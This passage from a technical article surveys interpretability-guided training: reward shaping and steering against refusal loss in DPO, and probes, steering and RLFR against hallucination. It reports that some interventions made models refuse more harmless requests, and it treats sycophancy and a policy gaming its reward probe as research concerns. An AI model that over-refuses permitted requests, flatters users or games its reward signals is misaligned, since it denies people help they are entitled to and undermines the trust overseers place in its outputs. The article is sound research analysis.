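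The choice of detector changed the results considerably, and AUC is a poor guide for choosing one. The difference-in-means vector for em dashes had an AUC of 0.95 but an F1 of only 0.41. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector flags the wrong tokens or misses the right ones. Because em dashes are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. An attention probe, which also takes earlier tokens into account, scored 1.00 on both measures.

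### Restoring refusals

The safeguards test matters more because it involves a serious fault already in the dataset. Bhalla's team used four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts as a refusal direction, then scored every training answer along it.

Reward shaping with a negative λ makes the pairs that favour refusal count for more. Suppose a refusal scores 1, a compliant answer scores −1, and λ is −1. If the refusal was preferred, the correction is −1 × (1 − (−1)) = −2. If the compliant answer was preferred, it is +2. At the start of training, the loss gives an uncorrected pair a weight of 0.5. The corrections change this weight to 0.88 when the refusal was preferred and 0.12 when the compliant answer was.

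The scores come from the model before DPO and from answers already in the dataset, so the policy can't improve its score by writing text that fools the detector.

The next table compares ordinary DPO with reward shaping and with filtering, which removed the 5% of pairs where a compliant answer most clearly beat a refusal. The left-hand figures are average rates of harmful responses across several benchmarks, and the right-hand figures show how often the model complied with harmless requests.

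| Model | Harmful: DPO | Harmful: filtering | Harmful: shaping | Harmless: DPO | Harmless: filtering | Harmless: shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 100% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 85.6% |

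Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful responses in all four models, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO's. Raising the weight made a model more likely to refuse, so developers can choose how cautious to make it.

Goodfire calls the outcome a "Pareto improvement", meaning that safety and performance both improve. That is true if performance means benchmark accuracy and the comparison is with the model before DPO, but it leaves out how the models handle harmless requests. In three of the four models, the version with reward shaping refused more harmless requests than the model did before DPO. A developer who cares about needless refusals might well prefer filtering. With filtering, the 70-billion-parameter model's harmful responses fell to 5.0%, and it still complied with 94% of harmless requests.

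The table shows the best setting for each method, which overstates how well they all work. The effect is largest on the two smallest models, where the team tried four weights for reward shaping and three amounts of filtering. They tested only one setting of each on the two larger models, so those results are less affected.

Inoculation prompting had so little effect here that Bhalla and colleagues left it out of the results. They don't explain why it failed, but Riché's team found that the method worked poorly whenever a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait. A model that refuses harmful requests may also refuse an instruction to comply with them, in which case including the instruction during training wouldn't keep the model from learning to comply.

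### When training works around the vector

The team steered the chosen answers away from refusal, expecting training to compensate by making refusal stronger. This worked on Llama-3.1-8B, where harmful responses fell from 21.7% to 5.9%, though compliance with harmless requests also dropped, to 82%. Steering had little effect on the 70-billion-parameter model, where harmful responses fell only from 19.7% to 17.9%.

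To find out why, Bhalla's team steered each trained model along the original refusal direction at a range of strengths. In the models trained with this method, the direction had less effect than before, especially when used to make the model more compliant. Recalculating the direction from the trained model restored only part of the effect. A simple rotation of the direction can't explain this, because recalculating it would have corrected for the rotation.

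They attribute this to a conflict between the data and the vector. Dolci contains many pairs in which the compliant response is preferred, so training could lower the loss by making the model less sensitive to the vector instead of strengthening refusal. A developer who fears that outsiders will strip refusals from an open model might welcome that insensitivity, but it is a drawback for anyone who hopes to monitor or adjust refusal later.

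The team then steered the rejected answers instead. When the rejected answer is a refusal, the vector can account for the rejection, so training needs to change the weights less. On the 70-billion-parameter model, this reduced harmful responses to 8.8% while the model still complied with 98.8% of harmless requests. Reward shaping reduced harmful responses further, but this version of steering preserved more of the model's helpfulness.

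### Faults that appear only in certain contexts

The four narrow behaviours from the prompt-conditioned pipeline were much harder to remove. The table shows the best result for each, measured on 100 test prompts per behaviour. GPT-5.5 scored the fan fiction and the physics answers on scales from 1 to 7.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best intervention | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links that don't work | 37 | 412 | 354 | Text filter |
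| Benchmarks correctly named | 8% | 25% | 23% | Reward shaping |
| Odd fan-fiction content | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | Keyword filter |
| Praise for nonsense physics | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | Reward shaping |

Only the fall in broken links was statistically significant, and it undid about 15% of the damage. It came from using a plain text search to find and drop 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained links. Interpretability had helped the researchers notice the problem but played no part in this fix. Reward shaping with a learned direction left between 399 and 429 broken links, depending on the weight, compared with 412 for ordinary DPO.

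Even after the filter, the model produced more than nine times as many broken links as it had before DPO, so it must have learned to produce them partly from something other than chosen answers that contain links. Training on Dolci may, for example, reward answers that list authoritative-sounding institutions and publications, and a model that writes more such lists may add web addresses to them. Goodfire expects to need other remedies, such as rewriting the data or rewarding the model directly for fewer hallucinations.

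Bhalla and colleagues attribute the failures to their assumption of independence. Praise for nonsense physics, for example, combines a subject, a kind of user and a tone. If most of the flattery in the preference data occurs in physics answers, it is hard to learn a direction from those answers that captures the flattery without the physics. Suppressing that direction might also make the model engage less with physics. It would take examples from other subjects to suppress flattery in general.

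A shortage of examples causes a different problem, as the team found in their test on general sycophancy. Increasing the weight on a sycophancy score only returned the model's sycophancy to roughly its level before DPO, which was already high. At large weights, the model's accuracy fell.

The reward-shaping formula offers a possible explanation. The correction is the gap between the two answers' scores multiplied by λ, so if both answers flatter the user equally, it is zero however large λ is. In practice, a detector will give such answers slightly different scores by accident, and a large λ would magnify those differences. That could explain the loss of accuracy, although the team didn't test it.

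### Making a model playful or poetic

The researchers had more success strengthening a trait. They used the persona-vector recipe to build a vector for "playful" from 2,400 answers to a fixed set of 240 questions. They then used reward shaping to favour playful answers throughout Dolci. Playfulness rose steadily with the weight, but accuracy fell. Average accuracy across 17 reasoning tasks was 43.1% after ordinary DPO.

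| Weight | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.8 |
| 4 | −1.4 |
| 8 | −3.3 |
| 16 | −6.9 |
| 32 | −10.7 |

Mathematics and logic suffered most. At the highest weight, the score on a set of logic puzzles fell from 25.5% to almost nothing.

Claude Opus 4.7 judged the playfulness by comparing five answers from the playful model with five from the ordinary one. It knew which were which and had been told to expect a wide range of intensity and use the whole scale. The steady rise may therefore be partly due to the instructions. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single judge and tested only single replies, and that a broken answer can still score as very playful. They compared the model only with ordinary DPO, so the results don't show whether asking for playfulness in the prompt would have worked as well without reducing accuracy.

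Restricting the correction to relevant data avoided most of the damage. For a second trait, "poetic", the team applied reward shaping only to about 6,400 pairs whose chosen answers were creative writing (2.4% of the dataset). The model's creative writing became more metaphorical, while its other answers barely changed. Average accuracy ranged from 0.9 points below ordinary DPO to 0.3 points above it, even at twice the highest weight used for playfulness.

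The poetic model gained 40 Elo points on a creative-writing benchmark in which another model judges pairs of texts. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 56% of direct comparisons.

Bhalla's team takes the two successes as evidence that the earlier failures came from sparse data rather than a basic limit of reward shaping. That explanation fits the physics case but not the broken links. The text filter alone found answers with links in 3.75% of the pairs, a larger share than the creative writing that was enough for the poetic trait. Reward shaping still barely reduced the broken links, so entanglement or a poor direction is a more likely cause of that failure.

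Bhalla and colleagues propose a remedy, which they haven't tested, that represents how concepts nest. For example, bold text is a kind of Markdown formatting, which is part of an assistant-like style. Removing the general style component from the direction for bold text might leave something specific to bold. If the style direction is (1, 0) and the bold direction is (3, 2), subtracting the overlap leaves (0, 2).

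### How much the user's words decide

A user can specify a personality trait with a single adjective. Given the word "playful", Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the description and the opposing prompts that the persona-vector recipe needs. The resulting vector therefore depends on how Claude interprets the word. A user who had dry wit in mind would need to write a longer description or check the sample answers.

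The poetic vector contains no rule about when to be poetic, so restricting the trait to certain situations takes a second piece of text. The team used a long written prompt to have another language model sort the training pairs into creative writing and everything else. In inoculation prompting, the text acts more directly because training uses the instruction itself.

Researchers still chose the intervention, layer and weight, and judged how much accuracy to give up. None of the experiments started from a user's complaint about a particular answer. Goodfire hopes eventually to start from a complete written specification and predict what training data would produce the model it describes, but calls this a "north star goal".

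## Detecting and steering against hallucinations inside the model

Changing the preference training did little to reduce invented links. It may be easier to catch an invented link while the model is writing it. This requires the model's activations to be different when it writes an invented link, name or date than when it writes a real one.

Suppose a model is about to write that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1931. A detector that reads the model's activations might mark the year as doubtful, and software could then stop the model and have it say that it doesn't know. Neither step produces the right year, 1937, which the model can give only if it has that date stored and something makes it use it. The evidence so far that such methods work is fairly good for detection, mixed for abstention and weak for correction.

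### How a familiar name turns off a refusal

If a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replies that it can't find a record of him. If the user asks about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball". Researchers who traced the features behind the two replies found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever the model is talking to a user. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. Familiar names activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer.

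The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. But the edits had to be very large compared with the features' natural values, and turning on the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. The circuit they found is probably only part of the mechanism.

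It does suggest that some hallucinations start when the model recognises a person's name but hasn't stored the requested fact about them. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to weakly activate several "known answer" features, even though the model couldn't reliably name his papers. Suppressing those features eventually made Claude decline to answer.

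A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in Gemma 2 with SAEs. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If it got at least two facts about an entity right, they counted the entity as known, and if it got them all wrong, as unknown. They dropped the cases in between. For each SAE feature they then calculated

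s = (share of unknown entities on which it is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

and did the reverse to find features for known entities. To find a general feature rather than one that worked only for, say, athletes, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. A feature that scored 0.85 on players and 0.2 on songs would lose to one that scored 0.6 on everything.

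The top feature for unknown entities was active on the made-up film "20 Angry Men", while the top feature for known entities was active on the real film "12 Angry Men". As expected, the features for unknown entities were active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando's team then used the features to steer the chat version of the two-billion-parameter Gemma. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, up from a minority without steering. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, although in one example it led the model to invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama-3.1-8B. The edits were large, around twice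 the size of the activation.

The team also partly explained how the "unknown" direction works. Some attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another, fetch facts from the tokens of a name. Adding the direction made those heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the person. Steering this way stops invented answers by interfering with recall, so it also stops true ones.

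Another feature predicted errors on questions the model went on to answer. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". Its strength just before an answer began separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.732, which is better than guessing but far too weak to decide which answers a user should see.

### Flagging invented details as the model writes

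Probes with labelled training data do considerably better. Most early work tested them on trivia questions, where an answer contains a single claim. A long answer about a court case may contain dozens of names, dates and citations, and only some of them may be false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score such an answer token by token:

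1. The model writes long answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and publications, with an instruction to include as many specific details as possible.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet searches the web and labels each name, date or citation as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. The team counts the last two labels as hallucinations.
3. A probe reads each token's activation h near the end of the network and computes σ(w·h + b), the probability that the token belongs to an invented detail.
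4. The highest-scoring token in a phrase gives the phrase its score.

The last step reflects a finding by Orgad and colleagues, cited by Obeso's team, that the signal of an error is concentrated in a few tokens. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the final "02" may be wrong. If the tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the phrase takes the highest score, 0.9, because an average would hide the error.

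The team also built a stronger version by training small LoRA additions to the model's weights along with the probe. The table shows AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The second column gives the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty, based on its token probabilities or on how much the meaning varies across several of its answers to the same question.

| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
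|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical and mathematical questions came from datasets the probes were not trained on. The mathematics result is more surprising because a wrong solution need not contain an invented name or date. The probes may have learned a broader sign that the model is making a mistake.

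Probes transferred less well from short answers to long ones than in the other direction. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 below probes trained on long answers, however much trivia the team added. On trivia, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on trivia. Developers might train on trivia alone because it is much cheaper to label, but their detector would then be worse on long answers, where it is needed most.

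The LoRA probe's AUC of 0.90 summarizes its performance across all cut-offs, but using the probe requires choosing one. On long answers, it caught 72% of invented details at a cut-off where it also flagged 10% of the real ones. If 20 of the 100 details in a set of answers are invented, it catches about 14 and raises eight false alarms. If only five are invented, it catches three or four and raises nine or ten false alarms. As the model becomes more accurate, a larger share of the probe's flags are therefore false alarms.

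These figures also depend on the accuracy of Claude's labels. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. When the team planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Details that Claude couldn't verify count as hallucinations, so a true but obscure fact can be mislabelled, and the probe may have learned to detect obscurity as well as falsehood.

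LoRA additions can change the model's answers, unlike a linear probe. Obeso's team reduced this problem by penalising differences from the original model during training. With a suitable penalty, an eight-billion-parameter Llama kept its score on a general-knowledge test, and the probe still reached an AUC of 0.89. The team also reports anecdotally that some versions with little or no penalty became more cautious in their writing.

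### Truth or wording?

Some published detectors score even higher, but many of those scores are suspect. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, using models of up to 72 billion parameters. Four of the datasets supplied both the right and wrong answers, and *PARALLAX* reports that the text of the prompt revealed which were right. On HaluEval, one of those four, a baseline that compared only the wording of the answers reached an AUC of 0.98. A probe with the same score may have learned only how the dataset's creators write false answers.

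On HaluBench, where this shortcut didn't work, two probes trained on labelled examples, one of them a simple design from 2023, still reached about 0.91 and averaged 0.879 across twelve models. Methods that used no labels were close to chance. These results, from a separate team using a wider range of models, support Obeso's finding that probes trained on labels pick up a real signal.

The methods did much worse on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, where a hallucination is a claim that the documents don't support. Every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. This may be a different problem from recalling facts, because a claim can be true and familiar but missing from the documents. The test was also small. The researchers held back a fifth of their 500 answers for testing, and with only about 100 answers, a useless detector could easily score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62.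 The result rules out a strong detector of the kind they built, but not a modest one.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of the same dataset. Its probes read the activations of an observer model as it processes an answer that a different model wrote. The paper concludes that detection doesn't require access to the model that wrote the answer. It also acknowledges that the training and test labels came from the same annotation rules, so good test results can't show whether the probes detect unsupported claims or have just learned those rules.

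A simple detector seems to be enough. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared matched right and wrong answers in three models of about seven billion parameters. Most of the difference lay along a single direction, the difference between the two averages, and removing it reduced detection to chance. Ordinary logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.952 and did at least as well as twelve more elaborate designs. Lee and colleagues limit their claims to matched pairs. Wording can reveal which answer is right in this kind of data, so the ranking of the designs is more informative than the AUC.

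### Probes against the model's own confidence

The cheapest detector uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, which the software computes anyway. In Roy, Misra and colleagues' *Detection Without Correction* (2026), this beat probes in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. On 500 trivia questions, confidence had an AUC of 0.752 for Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.671 for the best probe. For Pythia-6.9B the figures were 0.761 and 0.660. (The paper's abstract puts the Pythia gap at 0.157, which doesn't match its own table.)

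These results agree with Obeso's more than the two papers' seemingly opposed conclusions suggest. On trivia with Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso's linear probe scored 0.918 and a simple measure of uncertainty over the next token scored 0.938, which only the LoRA probe beat. The linear probe clearly beat the uncertainty measure on trivia with the 70-billion-parameter model, and on long answers at both sizes. Roy and colleagues also had less training data, with a few hundred questions per model compared with the thousands of labelled answers Obeso's team had. For short answers from a small model, a developer should probably try the uncertainty measure, which needs no training, before training a probe.

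Unlike word probabilities, a probe can flag a likely hallucination before the model has written anything. In Roy's experiments, this early signal was weak, with an AUC of 0.630 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.663 for Pythia-1.4B.

### Mistakes the model has learned as facts

The mechanism in Claude and the features in Gemma both concern gaps in what a model has stored. They help much less with errors the model learned from its training data. If a thousand web pages gave the bridge's opening year as 1931, the model could store 1931 the same way it stores a true date, and its activations might indicate no uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues list flawed data among the causes of hallucination, but study only questions for which the model lacks the information.

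Labels from a web search help only partly. They mark 1931 as wrong in the training data, and the probe may learn that the model is often wrong about the dates of bridges. But the probe can't learn to separate a true claim from a false one if their activations look alike. None of these detection studies tested false claims that the model had learned with confidence, so their AUCs don't show how often a probe misses them.

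Using a different model as the detector might catch some of these errors. Obeso and colleagues passed each model's answers through the others and found that a probe's AUC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 on another model's text. Probes on larger models did better, and larger models' answers were harder for every probe to classify. Both patterns make sense if a probe relies partly on what its own model has stored. A probe on a model that has 1937 stored could flag another model's 1931, but not if both models learned the same mistake. Running a second model also takes far more compute than adding a probe to the first.

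### Stopping the answer

The simplest use of a detector is to interrupt the model. Obeso's team tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token's score passed a cut-off, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know".

Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right, so out of 100 questions it gave at most 24 right answers and at least 56 wrong ones. Lower cut-offs raised the share of its answers that were right. However, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which would leave about 12 of the 24. The team calls this impractical for real use.

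Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the user. Someone checking a drug dose may prefer 12 right answers and few wrong ones to 24 right answers mixed with 56 wrong ones, while someone who wants a list of possible leads to check would prefer the longer list. The software could also show doubtful words in a different colour and let the user decide, which keeps all the correct answers but also leaves the false ones in place. The next section covers RLFR, which instead uses probe scores as rewards in training.

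### Pushing activations towards the truth

Steering is meant to change the model's answer rather than block it. The best-known method is inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains probes on individual attention heads, selects the heads that best separate true statements from false ones, and shifts their outputs in the "true" direction as the model generates text. Researchers usually test it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions.

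TruthfulQA counts an answer such as "I have no comment" as truthful because it says nothing false, so the benchmark also measures how informative each answer is. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) used a related method that intervenes only on some answers and adjusts its strength for each. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering more attention heads and steering them harder made the answers more truthful but less informative, because the model increasingly avoided falsehoods by saying less.

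*REAL* (2025) shows how serious this problem can be. It proposes a better way to choose the heads and tests it with inference-time intervention and with LoFiT, which learns its changes to the selected heads. The table gives the percentages of answers that GPT-5-mini rated truthful and informative with the original selection of heads and with the new one.

| Model and method | Truthful | Informative |
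|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, inference-time intervention | 54.6 → 77.6 | 6.2 → 27.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, LoFiT | 67.7 → 75.2 | 18.7 → 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference-time intervention | 57.5 → 80.6 | 25.8 → 39.8 |

The two methods start from different scores on the same Llama model, so the left-hand figures presumably describe the original methods rather than the model without steering. If so, about one in sixteen of Llama's answers was informative under ordinary inference-time intervention. Choosing better heads improved both measures, which suggests that answers can become more truthful without becoming less informative. But the judge still rated most of the improved answers uninformative, so the rise in truthfulness doesn't show that the model stated more correct facts.

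A single general "truth" direction may also be the wrong choice for steering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) identified some directions that separate true from false statements in a single domain and one that does so across domains. When the team steered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model along them, most of the domain-specific directions strengthened its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction weakened it. The paper suggests that a general direction may be enough for monitoring, but that reliable steering seems to need a separate one for each domain. If so, a developer would have to identify the domain of every question before choosing a direction.

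### The persona vector and medical questions

Chen and colleagues' persona vector for hallucination targets a model's tendency to invent things. Subtracting the vector from the model's activations as it runs should weaken that tendency, but the vector contains no facts about particular things, such as bridges or dates.

A lower hallucination score could also mean that the model hedges or declines more often. There is some evidence that this vector affects more than hallucination. When Tang's team added it during training, it changed the models' refusals far more than their hallucinations. That experiment trained new weights with the vector present, so it is only indirect evidence about subtracting the vector at run time.

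A hackathon team tried steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical questions with features from Goodfire's SAE. The model received a multiple-choice question with a student's answer and had to judge whether the answer was right. Without steering, it hallucinated 26% of the time. Strengthening a feature labelled "Medical imaging techniques and procedures" to about 0.2 reduced the rate by 6%, which could mean a fall to 20% or only to about 24.4%. At some lower settings, the rate rose to around 75%.

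It is unclear why a feature for medical imaging should reduce false claims about medicine in general. The team had a better candidate, a feature about not recommending medical interventions, which had helped their classifiers predict hallucinations, but steering with it only made the model hallucinate more. One good setting could easily be luck when there are several features and steering strengths to choose from. The team warned that steering might harm performance on other tasks but did not measure this.

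They also got a weaker result when they tried to repeat Ferrando's analysis on diseases. No feature was active on nearly all of the unknown diseases and inactive on the known ones. They suggest that a larger model has partial knowledge of many more diseases, so the distinction between known and unknown is less clear. If that is right, steering that relies on this distinction may become less useful as models grow.

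### Can steering supply the right fact?

A steering vector is the same for every question, so it can't supply a specific answer such as the year 1937. At best, it can make the model rely more on what it has stored. That could help when the model has stored the right answer but tends to repeat a popular myth, but not when the model never learned the answer.

Roy's team tested directly whether steering could correct wrong answers. They took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it to the model's activations at one layer, just before the answer began. They tried six strengths on each of seven models, from 117 million to seven billion parameters, and no wrong answers became right.

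The team suggests that the direction might accompany errors without causing them, or that an edit at one layer and one position might be too crude. A correction rate of exactly zero in all 42 combinations is strange under either explanation. GPT-2 Small got more than 400 of the 500 questions wrong, and almost any disturbance that changed that many answers should correct a few by accident. The edits may have left most answers unchanged or turned them into nonsense, and the correction rate alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

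Inference-time intervention edits many attention heads throughout the answer, so Roy's result doesn't show that it fails. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a shift towards correct answers, but it compared the probabilities of answers the researchers had supplied. A model that ranks 1937 above 1931 when given both may still write neither when it has to produce the date itself.

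## Training a model on probe scores to hallucinate less

Reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR) trains a model to correct or withdraw its own doubtful claims. Unlike steering, it changes the model's weights. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire developed the method in *Features as Rewards* (2026) and tested it on Gemma-3-12B-IT. Goodfire's claim to have reduced hallucinations by 58% comes from this paper.

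Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every sample, and the training run used nearly 12 million short texts. Checking whether a claim is true usually takes a web search, which would be far too expensive to repeat that often. The team instead paid for a large set of checks in advance, trained probes to predict the results from the model's activations, and used the probes' scores as rewards.

### Probes that imitate a fact-checker

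The questions came from LongFact++, a collection that Obeso's team had built for their own hallucination probes. As in their experiments, each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible. Gemma answered about 21,000 questions four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, then labelled the answers:

1. It listed every checkable claim in an answer, about 65 on average.
2. It searched the web and marked each claim as supported, not supported or impossible to settle.
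3. It repeated the search. If the two verdicts differed, the claim counted as impossible to settle.

Of nearly five million claims, 65.5% were supported, 22.9% were unsupported, and 11.6% were unsettled. Only the unsupported claims, about 15 per answer, count as hallucinations here. Obeso's team had counted the unsettled claims as hallucinations too.

Two probes, trained on these labels, monitor the model's writing. The localisation probe estimates whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it, which divides the text into claims. The classification probe then uses the activations across a whole claim to estimate the probability that the claim is false. It had an AUC of 0.94 on held-out data. The monitor flags any claim that scores above 0.7. For example, the localisation probe would mark out "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1931" as a claim, and the classification probe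 might give it 0.8, so the monitor would flag it.

### Maintain, correct or retract

When the monitor flags a claim, the software opens a separate prompt. It presents Gemma's answer as the work of a student and says that another grader has questioned the claim. Gemma has no web access and must choose one of three actions:

- **Maintain** the claim if it is certain the claim is true.
- **Correct** the claim if it knows what is wrong and what the right answer is.
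- **Retract** the claim if it doesn't know.

It then writes a short note that continues the student's answer, such as "actually, let me check that", followed by the correction.

Before training, Gemma was bad at fixing its own hallucinations. Given 1.14 million of them, it defended 39.5%, tried to correct 47.7% and retracted 12.8%. Gemini graded the notes and found that only 14.7% of the corrections succeeded. Most of the others missed the error. Retractions succeeded 69.4% of the time, because Gemma only had to identify the doubtful detail and admit uncertainty, without supplying the right fact.

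Gemini's grades trained two more probes, one for corrections and one for retractions. These two supply the rewards.

### How the reward works

For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 notes. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes each note. Because they don't use the policy's own activations, the policy can't raise its score just by changing how it represents a false claim.

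Prasad and colleagues describe the reward as a product of three scores: whether the note is legible, whether it has substance, and how highly the probe rates it. Gemma itself judges the first two. Multiplying the scores means that a note with no substance earns nothing, however much the probe likes it. The detailed rules are slightly more complicated:

- A note that is illegible, badly formatted or too long gets −0.2.
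- A note that lacks substance, or doesn't do what its label promises, gets 0.
- A correction gets the correction probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. If it replaces a specific detail with something vaguer, it can't get more than 0.65.
- A retraction gets 0.65 × (p − λ), where p is the retraction probe's score and the value in brackets is limited to the same range.

The adjustable penalty λ stops the policy from retracting everything. After each training step it changes to

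λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

The target is 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. If half the notes are retractions, λ rises by 0.02, which slightly lowers the reward for retracting.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the policy writes that it isn't sure when the bridge opened. If the retraction probe scores this note 0.9, the reward is 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. Writing "1937" instead earns more only if the correction probe scores that note above 0.52. If the probe is calibrated, the policy therefore does best by correcting a claim when the correction has a better than even chance of being right, and retracting the claim otherwise.

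Training then makes notes that score above the average for their group of 32 more likely, and those below it less likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from an earlier copy of itself. The team trained for 360 steps, with 32,768 notes in each.

The published rules reward only corrections and retractions. Standing by a claim the monitor flagged earns no reward, even if the claim is true.

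### What changed during training

The next table shows the effects of these rules, using the paper's results averaged over three random seeds, with one note per flagged claim. The "fixed" and "retracted" columns give the shares of correctly flagged hallucinations that the note fixed or retracted, as judged by Gemini.

| Training step | Fixed | Retracted | Wrongly flagged true claims left alone | Hallucinations per answer |
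|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% | 17.5 |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% | 17.5 |
| 96 | 10% | 21% | under 1% | 17.3 |
| 180 | 12% | 32% | 1% | 16.4 |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0% | 15.8 |

Gemma first learned to retract, which is the easier skill. Retractions then fell sharply while corrections rose, probably because λ had made retracting less rewarding. Over the same period, Gemma stopped defending true claims, and by the end it corrected or retracted essentially everything the monitor flagged.

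The last column shows that Gemma's long answers also contained 10% fewer hallucinations after training, even though the rewards applied only to the notes. The trained and original models' word probabilities differed more on false claims than on true ones. The gap was 24–31% in the paper's table but 10–20% in its text, and it varied a lot between answers.

### What the 58% counts

The headline figure is for the trained model running with its monitor. As Gemma writes an answer, the software inserts each correction or retraction right after the flagged claim, leaving the false claim in place, and Gemma continues from there. In one example that the team selected, Gemma writes that Babe Ruth was a "12-time World Series champion", then corrects the number to seven, and the evaluation treats the hallucination as resolved.

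The headline system also uses best-of-32 sampling. It generates 32 notes for each flagged claim, takes a majority vote on the action, and keeps the note with the highest probe score among those with the winning action.

The number of hallucinations left in an answer is then

H + D − R

where H is the number Gemini finds, D is the number of true claims that the model wrongly corrected or retracted, and R is the number of hallucinations it successfully fixed or retracted. For the full system this is 9.57 + 0.90 − 3.10 = 7.37 per answer. The original Gemma averaged 17.53, and 7.37 is 58% lower. The three seeds gave reductions of between 57% and 59%.

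Out of every 100 hallucinations in the original answers, the changes in the model remove 10. The inserted notes prevent another 35.4 from appearing later in the answer. Direct repair removes a net 12.5, since it resolves 17.7 hallucinations but spoils 5.2 true claims. About 42 remain.

The next table compares the full system with simpler versions. Each figure is a percentage of the original hallucinations, and most are calculated from the paper's counts per answer. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

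| System | Changes in the model | Prevented by inserted notes | Direct repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma, notes kept separate | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Original Gemma, notes inserted | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, notes inserted | −1 | 33 | 8 | 39 |
| RLFR, notes kept separate | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| RLFR, notes inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| RLFR, notes inserted, best of 32 | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

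Attaching the monitor to the original Gemma and inserting its notes reduces hallucinations by about 31% without any reinforcement learning, more than half of the 58% reduction. Training raises the reduction to 56.6%, and best-of-32 sampling adds little. Running the trained model without the probes would give only the 10% reduction.

The supervised fine-tuning version was trained on the same data as the reward probes. Its total of 39.4% suggests that reinforcement learning adds something that imitating examples doesn't. But the team evaluated this version on a single seed and tried only two learning rates, one of which made the model unstable. The paper lists the change in this model's own hallucinations as −0.01%, but the other figures add up only if it hallucinated about 1% more than before, so the percent sign is probably a mistake.

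### Why do inserted notes prevent later errors?

Goodfire's blog post, also titled *Features as Rewards*, offers two explanations. An early correction stops the model from building further claims on a mistake, and reading its own corrections may make the model more careful about facts in general.

Inserting notes reduced the number of hallucinations by 39% but the number of claims per answer by only 7%, from about 63 to 59, so the drop in hallucinations isn't mainly due to the model saying less. The share of claims that were false fell from about 25% to 16%.

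Some of this benefit might be available without a probe. A developer could prompt Gemma to be careful and to say when it is unsure, or insert "let me check that" at random points. The main comparison tests neither option, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit depends on flagging the right claims. Prompting is especially worth testing because the prompts in this experiment asked for as much detail as possible.

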